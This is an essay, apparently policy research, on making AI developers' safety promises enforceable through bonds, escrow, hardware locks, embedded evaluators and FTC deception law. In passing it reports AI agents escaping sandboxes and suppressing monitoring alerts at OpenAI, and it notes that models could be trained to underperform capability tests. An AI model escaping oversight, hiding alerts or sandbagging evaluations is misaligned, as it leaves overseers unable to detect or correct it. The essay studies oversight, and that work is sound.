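A 1977 federal law requires American coal companies to post a bond before they start mining, and they get it back once they have restored the land. If they don't, the state takes the money and restores the land itself. In *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, counted about $10.2 billion in such guarantees.

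West Virginia's bonds for mine cleanup show how a compulsory bond can fail. In 2001 the state set them at $1,000 to $5,000 an acre, and twenty years later it had not raised them, although cleanup had become much more expensive. The West Virginia Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021) estimated that bonds covered about 10% of the cost. A state fund, financed mainly by a tax on coal, is supposed to cover the rest. According to West Virginia University's *West Virginia's Mine Land Reclamation System* (2024), the bonds and the fund together held $1.1 billion, against estimated costs of $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion. A 2023 bill to raise the bonds never reached a vote.

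A penalty is a weak threat if collecting it would do the enforcer too much harm. When a mining company called ERP abandoned its mines in March 2020, the insurer that had issued two-thirds of the state's bonds by value was liable for $125 million. The state regulator feared that collecting the money would bankrupt the insurer and then the state fund, so it asked a court to put ERP's business under a receiver.

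Some regulators also accepted self-bonds, in which a company guarantees the cleanup with only its own finances. *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* found that companies already in bankruptcy had issued $2.4 billion of the $3.86 billion in self-bonds outstanding. An AI developer that promises to pay a fine out of future revenue is making the same kind of guarantee.

Even a large bond does little if the company never has to finish the job. GAO's second *Coal Mine Reclamation* audit, from October 2026, found that over half of the more than 5,000 coal permits had seen no production since 2000, and that companies had not restored hundreds of the sites. *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned* (Ward, 2026) reports that the federal regulator had set no clear standards for when cleanup must happen. A company can therefore leave a mine idle for decades without clearly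 forfeiting any of its bond.

Texas had more success with oil and gas. Small drillers there could cause damage they couldn't pay for and then go bankrupt, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A 2001 law made drillers buy insurance against damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental records improved substantially and that they produced less, with most of the lost production moving to larger firms with better records. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on each driller's finances and safety history, so dangerous drillers paid more. Insurers would find it harder to price an AI developer's promise because they would have few past accidents to learn from.

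### Pricing a three-month delay

Suppose a developer promises to hold back each new model for three months while outsiders test it. The figures here are invented. Skipping the delay would earn the developer an extra $200 million a month, so the gain from breaking the promise, G, is $600 million. If someone proves the breach, the developer forfeits its deposit, D, and loses another $100 million as customers and staff leave. The penalty, L, is therefore D + $100 million.

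A promise holds only if G is smaller than both the expected penalty, qL, and the cost of amending the promise openly, A. The first condition gives

600 < q × (D + 100), so D > 600/q − 100

| Chance that a breach leads to forfeiture (q) | The deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5.9 billion |
| 40% | $1.4 billion |
| 90% | $567 million |

The second condition depends on the escrow agreement. If the board can withdraw the promise and take the deposit back, A is perhaps $50 million in bad press, and the developer will withdraw the promise however large the deposit is. If withdrawing the promise also forfeits the deposit, A is D + 50, so any deposit above $550 million deters an amendment. At a 40% chance of forfeiture, the deposit still has to exceed $1.4 billion to deter a breach.

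Raising q is cheaper than raising D. In the smoking trial, clients got their money back only if they passed the test, so hiding their smoking didn't help. An escrow agent could likewise return the deposit only when a named evaluator certifies that the developer waited three months. Release dates are public, so a q of 90% might be realistic for a model on general sale. It would be lower for a model that the developer used only internally.

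A deposit is also expensive to hold. If the developer could earn 10% a year on $1.4 billion elsewhere and the escrow account pays 4%, the deposit costs it $84 million a year. A surety bond for the same amount with a 2% annual premium would cost $28 million a year. The developer would still have a reason to keep its promise, because a surety, unlike an ordinary insurer, can demand repayment from the developer after paying a claim.

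The largest developers may not be able to put up a large enough deposit. If the delay cost $2 billion a month instead of $200 million, and the chance of forfeiture were 40%, the deposit would have to be nearly $15 billion. No start-up has that much cash to spare, and a developer that has it may no longer want to commit it.

Shares could solve part of this problem, since their value tends to rise with the company's success, as G does. If each of Anthropic's seven co-founders escrowed 5% of their roughly $20 billion in shares, the deposit would be about $7 billion, and people who can influence the decision would bear the loss. But they already plan to give most of this wealth away, so they might not mind much if the forfeited shares went to charity. Shares also lose value when a company falls behind its rivals, which is when it is most tempted to skip the delay.

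### Will a court let the money go?

An American court might well reject a large agreed sum as a penalty, since a safety institute loses no money when a developer skips its tests. English law is more flexible. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), a businessman sold much of his stake in an advertising group and then broke his promise not to compete with it. The UK Supreme Court let the buyer withhold the remaining installments because the buyer had a legitimate interest in protecting what it had bought. A safety institute could argue that it has a similar interest in careful testing, though no court appears to have decided such a case.

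Paying in advance helps because the developer then has to sue to get its money back, though it might still win. In *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993), a buyer of land in Jamaica missed the payment deadline and lost a 25% deposit. The Privy Council, Jamaica's highest court of appeal, ordered the seller to return it because the customary deposit was only 10%. Legislation would be safer than a contract, since a statute can authorize a forfeit directly, as the mining laws do.

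### Licenses that nobody can withdraw

With an irrevocable license, nobody has to sue the developer to enforce its promise. If a company licenses a patent to everyone and later changes its mind, it has to sue the users, who can use the license as a defense.

This works only if the company has made a definite promise. In 2014 Elon Musk announced that the carmaker Tesla would not sue anyone who used its patents "in good faith". Tesla did not define the phrase, and *Biting the Hand That Feeds You* (2016) concludes that the pledge is probably not an enforceable contract but argues that courts should make it one.

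In 2005 IBM promised not to assert 500 listed patents against open-source software. It called the promise irrevocable, except toward anyone who sued open-source projects over intellectual property. In 2010 IBM sent a list of patents to TurboHercules, a company that sold services based on open-source software. Because IBM had published the list of pledged patents, critics easily noticed that two of them were on the list sent to TurboHercules. IBM then confirmed that it would not assert the pledged patents against any open-source software.

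Contreras (2015) proposed a state-sponsored public registry to make such pledges easier to find and enforce. He also helped build a database of more than 300 patent pledges, which keeps copies in case companies alter or delete the originals.

Licenses are of limited use for safety because they can only allow other people to do things. A developer could permanently license its safety inventions to every rival, or give an evaluator a permanent right to publish test results, but it can't use a license to promise to stop training.

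An irrevocable grant also makes mistakes permanent. If OpenAI discovered that one of its open models could help someone build a weapon, it could not withdraw the license, and people would already have copies. A deposit can instead penalize a developer for preventing harm. If hackers were exploiting a flaw that only the new model could repair, the developer would have to leave people exposed for three months or lose $1.4 billion.

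The Philippine savings accounts let clients withdraw early in an emergency if they produced a hospital bill, a death certificate for a relative, or official proof that they were moving away. No client used this exception in the first six months. A deposit agreement could similarly let an outside body waive the delay, provided that the body publishes its reasons and gains nothing from the release.

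### Chips that hold their owner to a rule

Courts and escrow agents act after a breach, but AI chips could be designed to prevent one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could block any operation that breaks a rule. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

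The owner could commit its chips to a rule for a fixed term, such as no training run above a certain size for twelve months, and could not cancel it early. The processor would sign a message with its secret key to prove to others that the rule was in force. Owners could promise to renew each commitment some time before it expired, so a missed renewal would serve as a warning. The signed messages could also help rivals check on one another.

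In terms of the earlier test, the hardware takes away G rather than adding a penalty, as long as the developer has no other chips. A developer that locked half its chips could train the forbidden model on the other half, or on rented ones. To prove it had kept its promise, it would have to account for every large group of chips it used.

Computation is also easier to measure than danger. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could halt training once a model scores too high on a capability test, but they acknowledge that a developer could train the model to underperform. A developer might also get around a size limit by building one system out of several smaller models. If the rule contains a bug, the owner may be unable to fix it until the term ends, which is a good reason to keep early terms short.

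The proposal was only a design when Petrie and colleagues published it in April 2025, though some components already existed, including chips that encrypt their data and prove how they are configured. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version is feasible, but warned that strong physical security and reliable methods of proof could take several years to develop. Early versions might depend on locks, seals and cameras. No AI developer is publicly known to have bound its own chips in this way. A temporary cap on the size of training runs would be the most practical first step, because the chips would only have to count computation, not evaluate what a model can do.

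## Outside monitors

An escrow agent can't return a deposit or treat it as forfeited until someone certifies whether the developer kept its promise. Attorneys general and judges also need evidence from inside the company. A monitor, an outsider who checks what the developer does and reports on it, can supply that evidence.

Monitors raise q, the chance that someone notices, proves and acts on a breach. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for sabotage before its own staff use it, and then skips a test. With invented numbers, there is an 80% chance that the monitor can see the records, a 50% chance that it asks about this test, a 90% chance that it can publish what it finds, and a 50% chance that a regulator or board then acts. So

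q = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18

If the developer can cut evidence from the report, and this lowers the chance of publication to 30%, q drops to 6%. If the monitor can examine only released models, q is close to zero even if the monitor can publish freely. A monitor that the developer pays or can dismiss also has a reason to ask easier questions and write milder reports.

### Checking promises from public documents

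*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* shows how much outsiders can find out without a monitor. It covers the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

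OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that guards its weights well and keeps quiet about it gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed, and there can be good security reasons for keeping quiet. High scores can mislead too, since they rely on what companies say about themselves. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than compliance. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them.

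### The Gujarat experiment

Giving a monitor access doesn't help if the monitor has a reason to lie. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

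- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms.

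The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. Because the trial tested the changes together, it can't show which mattered most.

An AI version could draw evaluators at random from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organizations have the skills. Repeating tests would also be less informative than in Gujarat, where auditors compared a number with a legal limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR but was writing for herself, thinks most of companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify and that evaluators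 should focus on producing new evidence.

### Moving evaluators into the building

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with nearly the same access as an employee.

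In September 2026 Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, assigned them to verify that a developer follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

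Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

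OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are more limited than Anthropic's arrangement, and the table compares them.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Employee-like, including internal tools | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
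| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, with training and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | As above, and OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
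| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | As above for redactions, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own pilot, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the September White House accord, which calls for less than Altman did.

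### How the contracts limit the evaluators

OpenAI sets the boundaries of each assessment, and the evaluators choose their questions within them. METR, for example, can set its own priorities, but initially for only one training run, so OpenAI could leave out a run where it expected trouble. Transluce's contract has a good partial remedy. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can draw their own conclusions.

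Talking to staff is harder. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. There are also limits on what Apollo can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can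 report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the Hugging Face attack involved unreleased models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. But the public would learn of a problem with an internal model only if the committee or OpenAI disclosed it.

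Developers have reasons to restrict access. Evaluators who see several rivals' secrets are an attractive target for thieves, and METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A short delay in publication can also be sensible when a report describes a weakness that hackers could exploit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a clause should set a maximum delay, because otherwise the developer can prolong the fix until people have lost interest in the report.

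METR and Transluce accept no payment for these assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat case. But they can't do their main job without access from developers, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Developers also let METR use their models for free, and METR says it does so for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR gets some protection from its donors, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

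Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may still make models safer, but an outsider should give less weight to a favorable report from a company that the developer might buy.

The developer also controls whether the evaluator comes back. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI could decline to renew a critical evaluator's agreement instead of dismissing the evaluator. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access, but have not settled the details.

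### The first reports

METR published its main findings on Anthropic on 5 November. Its staff had started work there in August, before Anthropic announced the embedded team. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

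METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so the right is much broader than a promise of narrow redactions suggests.

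METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and tell readers how far those conclusions depended on the missing evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they are relying on METR's judgment. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, because outside scientists who see only a verdict can't tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly with the company.

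On the same day, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on AI doing AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A trigger needs findings like this, because they come from someone other than the developer and concern a threshold the developer set itself.

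METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it wrote that the same section of the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In October, before the new agreements, METR also described how one of its staff and someone from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. None of OpenAI's four evaluators appears to have published a report under the November agreements by early December, and Transluce was only due to start that month.

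### Employees as a second channel

Employees often know about a breach before any evaluator does, because they read the internal messages and hear the real reasons for decisions. They also far outnumber evaluators, but they have more to lose by speaking up.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After journalists exposed the practice, OpenAI dropped it and said it would not enforce the agreements. A company that can punish former employees for talking can lower q for any pledge without changing its safety policy.

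OpenAI has published a *Raising Concerns Policy*, which bans retaliation against people who report problems in good faith and covers AI safety concerns. The company also runs an anonymous hotline and acknowledges that employees may go to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office. In an undated comparison, AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment by a frontier developer. At the time, Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs.

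An internal policy has the same weakness as other pledges, since the company can change it. California's SB 53 provides firmer protection. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But the law doesn't cover many people who might see a breach, such as engineers who don't work on safety and contractors, and it doesn't protect employees who go to journalists.

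OpenAI's rules for Apollo separate employee reports from outside evaluation, though the two should reinforce each other. Apollo must tell OpenAI before hearing the details of a report, so an engineer with evidence of a breach is unlikely to approach it. A better contract would let any employee speak to the evaluator in confidence. The evaluator could then look for documents that prove the claim, so that it could publish the finding without identifying the employee.

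### When the monitor can't stop anything

None of these evaluators can halt a training run or block a release, so critics argue that they give a developer credibility without restraining it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small and some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank supervision, because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and their agency can order it to change its practices.

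The Gujarat example partly answers this. The auditors couldn't shut down a plant either, but accurate reports still reduced pollution because they went to a regulator with the power to punish. A monitor raises q, and something else has to supply L, the penalty. In California, an evaluator's report could help the attorney general show that a developer had broken its framework or misled the public about it. If the evaluator reports to a body that can halt releases, as Transluce does, that body already has the missing power and needs only good information.

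METR's reports also seem too critical to be just for show. METR disputed Anthropic's reasoning in May and raised doubts about its threshold in November. But METR also agreed in November that the actual risk was low, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without giving up much. Nobody has yet seen what a developer does when an embedded evaluator concludes that a valuable model is too dangerous to keep training.

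Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Removing a troublesome monitor is an easy way to amend a pledge, and founders can make it harder. The evaluator's contract could run for three years, with the full budget paid into a separate account at the start. Anthropic already needs its Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval to choose outside reviewers for its risk reports, and it could require the same approval before dismissing the embedded team. A team that left early could have the right to publish its reasons without redactions, except for security details.

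The contract could also attach consequences to the evaluator's findings. For example, if the evaluator reports that a model may have crossed a threshold, the contract could require the developer to treat the threshold as crossed until its board publishes a reply and an independent body accepts it. The developer then couldn't ignore the report, even though the evaluator still couldn't stop anything by itself.

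The most durable fix is a law. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation should require embedded evaluators, testing and auditing. A statute could also copy Gujarat by having a public body assign and pay the evaluators, which few developers would choose to do alone. Until such a law exists, outsiders should be cautious about treating an evaluator's presence as evidence of safety. If regulators and customers scrutinize a developer less because METR is embedded there, and METR can't see or publish the important evidence, q may be lower than it was before the evaluators arrived.

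## Consumer-protection law as an enforcer of safety promises

A monitor can report a breach, but someone else has to punish it. Most of the enforcers described so far can punish a breach only because the developer gave them the right. Consumer-protection agencies don't need the developer's consent. They can sue a company for deception if it breaks a public promise, even one that was never part of a contract.

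The main American consumer-protection agency is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but every state has a similar law. The federal act mostly exempts genuine charities, so the FTC could act more easily against OpenAI's operating company than against its nonprofit parent.

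### What counts as deception

In a policy statement sent to Congress, the FTC (1983) divided deception into three elements.

The FTC must first show that the company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead consumers. It doesn't have to prove that anyone believed a false claim. An omission counts if it makes the rest of the message misleading. For example, if a developer advertises that outsiders tested its model but doesn't mention that they tested an earlier version with stronger safeguards, the advertisement could be deceptive even though every word of it is true.

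The FTC then asks how a reasonable consumer would understand the message as a whole. Fine print might not correct a false headline. But a company isn't liable for every silly misreading, and the policy statement quotes an old ruling that a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America. If the company is addressing a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message, since a hospital's security team, for example, will read a safety report differently than a teenager would.

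Finally, the claim must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect a consumer's decision about the product. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material. A developer could still argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a promise about how it tests unreleased frontier models, since such a promise mainly protects people other than its customers. The FTC could reply that companies publicize these promises because they expect customers to care.

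Unfairness is a separate offense that doesn't require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". A practice is fraudulent in this sense if it is likely to deceive members of the public. It is unlawful if it violates almost any other law, which could include SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, but the attorney general can sue without showing that anyone did.

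### When a broken promise becomes a false statement

The claim "We tested this model" is true or false when a company publishes it, but nobody knows yet whether the company will keep a promise to test every model. Ordinary fraud law therefore treats a promise as a statement about the speaker's present intentions. The promise is a lie if the speaker never meant to keep it, but this is hard to prove.

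The FTC has used a simpler method, comparing the promise with what the company did while the promise was in force, regardless of the company's intentions. A present-tense policy, such as "we monitor every test", is even easier to judge because it becomes false when the company stops monitoring.

Opinions get more protection than statements of fact. A chief executive who writes "we believe this model is safe" hasn't deceived anyone just because the model later causes harm. According to the FTC's policy statement, an opinion is actionable if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, if it misrepresents the speaker's qualifications or the basis for the opinion, or if consumers would reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

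The FTC also generally ignores puffery, the vague or exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. "We care deeply about safety" is probably puffery. Context can change this, though. A company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" could not defend the phrase as puffery, because it appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

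### Gateway Learning's quiet change

Gateway Learning sold Hooked on Phonics reading products for children. Its website promised that the company would not sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 the company began renting out names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with the age range and sex of customers' children. In June it rewrote its policy to allow this, but didn't tell the customers who had relied on the old one.

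The FTC brought three charges in *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004). It alleged that Gateway's promises were false because the company had rented the data anyway, and that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. It also alleged that changing the policy without notice was itself deceptive, because the old policy had promised to notify customers of material changes.

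Gateway settled, agreeing to get customers' consent before sharing the old data and to give up the $4,608 it had earned. An official quoted in the FTC announcement said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

The closest equivalent to the old data is a commitment that a customer has already made in reliance on a safety pledge. If a hospital signs a three-year contract because a developer promises outside testing of every update, and the developer drops the testing after a year, the hospital is in much the same position as Gateway's customers. A monthly subscriber can cancel. Members of the public who never bought anything have no obvious equivalent, although the pledge may have been meant to protect them.

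The charge over notice applies more easily to AI safety promises. If a developer promises 60 days' notice before weakening its safety framework and then weakens it without notice, it has broken a second promise, and that breach is very easy to check.

In a February 2024 blog post, the FTC warned AI companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to loosen a privacy policy through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" so that they can train models on customers' data. The post covers promises about data, and the FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case on similar grounds over a safety framework.

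On this reasoning, a company takes a greater risk by abandoning a promise and leaving it on its website than by deleting it openly. For example, if OpenAI no longer intends to keep its Charter's promise to stop competing and start assisting, the Charter page could be misleading. But the FTC would struggle to show that the page affected anyone's decision to use ChatGPT.

### Facebook's first and second offenses

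In November 2011 Facebook settled an eight-count FTC complaint. The FTC alleged, among other things, that the company had made users' private friend lists public without warning and had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to. Facebook paid no fine but accepted an order that banned further misrepresentations about privacy, required users' consent before it overrode their privacy settings, and imposed independent audits for 20 years. The order became final in August 2012.

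According to the FTC (2019), Facebook violated its 2012 privacy order with the agency within months. In late 2012 the company removed a notice from its main privacy page warning users that their friends' apps could collect their data. In April 2014 it promised to end this collection, but the FTC alleged that some of it continued until at least June 2018. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year.

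The difference between the two penalties comes mainly from the order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, but it can seek civil penalties when a company violates an order. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2019) noted that five of the six counts in the 2019 complaint rested on the 2012 order. The Supreme Court made first offenses cheaper still in 2021, when it ruled in *AMG Capital Management v FTC* that the agency couldn't use its quickest route to court to recover money for consumers.

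Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a safety promise would earn a developer $400 million and that the FTC has a 30% chance of proving it. If a first offense costs $100 million in legal fees and compliance work, the expected penalty, qL, is $30 million, so the developer breaks the promise. Once the developer is under an order and faces a $5 billion penalty, qL rises to $1.5 billion, and the developer is better off keeping its promise. The developer can therefore profit from breaking its promise once, and if the model is dangerous, one breach may be enough to cause serious harm.

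Enforcement was also slow. Facebook exposed the friend lists in December 2009 and agreed to the large penalty nine and a half years later. An AI developer could release many generations of models in that time.

Besides imposing a fine, Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC created a privacy committee of independent directors whom only a supermajority of the board could remove. An outside assessor, whom the FTC could approve or dismiss, had to gather its own evidence instead of relying on management. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and faced personal penalties for certifying falsely. AI founders could adopt all of these measures voluntarily, but Facebook accepted them only after the regulator had caught it twice. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did little about Facebook's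 unjust gains.

Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's legal theories. The cases show what the agency is willing to allege, and other companies' lawyers take that seriously, but a judge could still reject the same theories in a case about AI safety.

### The federal investigation and the state lawsuits

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

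On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. The request for both marketing material and security records would fit a deception case, in which the agency would need to compare the two.

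These demands aren't accusations that either company broke the law, and the FTC doesn't appear to have filed a complaint as of early December. The agency may have political reasons to act or hold back. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has been responding to the same incidents.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, and its attorney general alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The suit's ten counts include deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

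Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate suits in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and encourage people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections, such as parental controls, and wanted policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that a similar consumer-protection strategy had won $942 million from Meta.

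Most of the states' claims against OpenAI concern the safety of a consumer product, which is where deception law fits best. But Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some of the states also made demands that would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values. A judge may well hesitate to order this under a law about misleading consumers.

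### California's complaint against OpenAI

California's lawsuit of 16 November, which arose from the Hugging Face attack, is the most direct attempt so far to use consumer-protection law against a frontier developer's claims about its safety practices. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so unlike the 2025 agreement with California, it directly covers the company that trains the models.

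Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading:

- OpenAI ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in sandboxes (isolated research environments) secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage.
- It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models during testing, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also cites OpenAI's later disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

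The introduction to the complaint paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, and their exact wording will matter. A promise of "constant" oversight is a factual claim that OpenAI's logs could disprove. "Robust" is closer to puffery, though a reasonable reader might take it to mean that the monitoring was effective if it appears next to a description of how the monitoring works. Bonta would have an easier case with business customers, who give OpenAI's agents access to their computers, than with people who use ChatGPT for recipes.

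The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone, so OpenAI could lose the case even if it wins the argument about its wording. A public nuisance is an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

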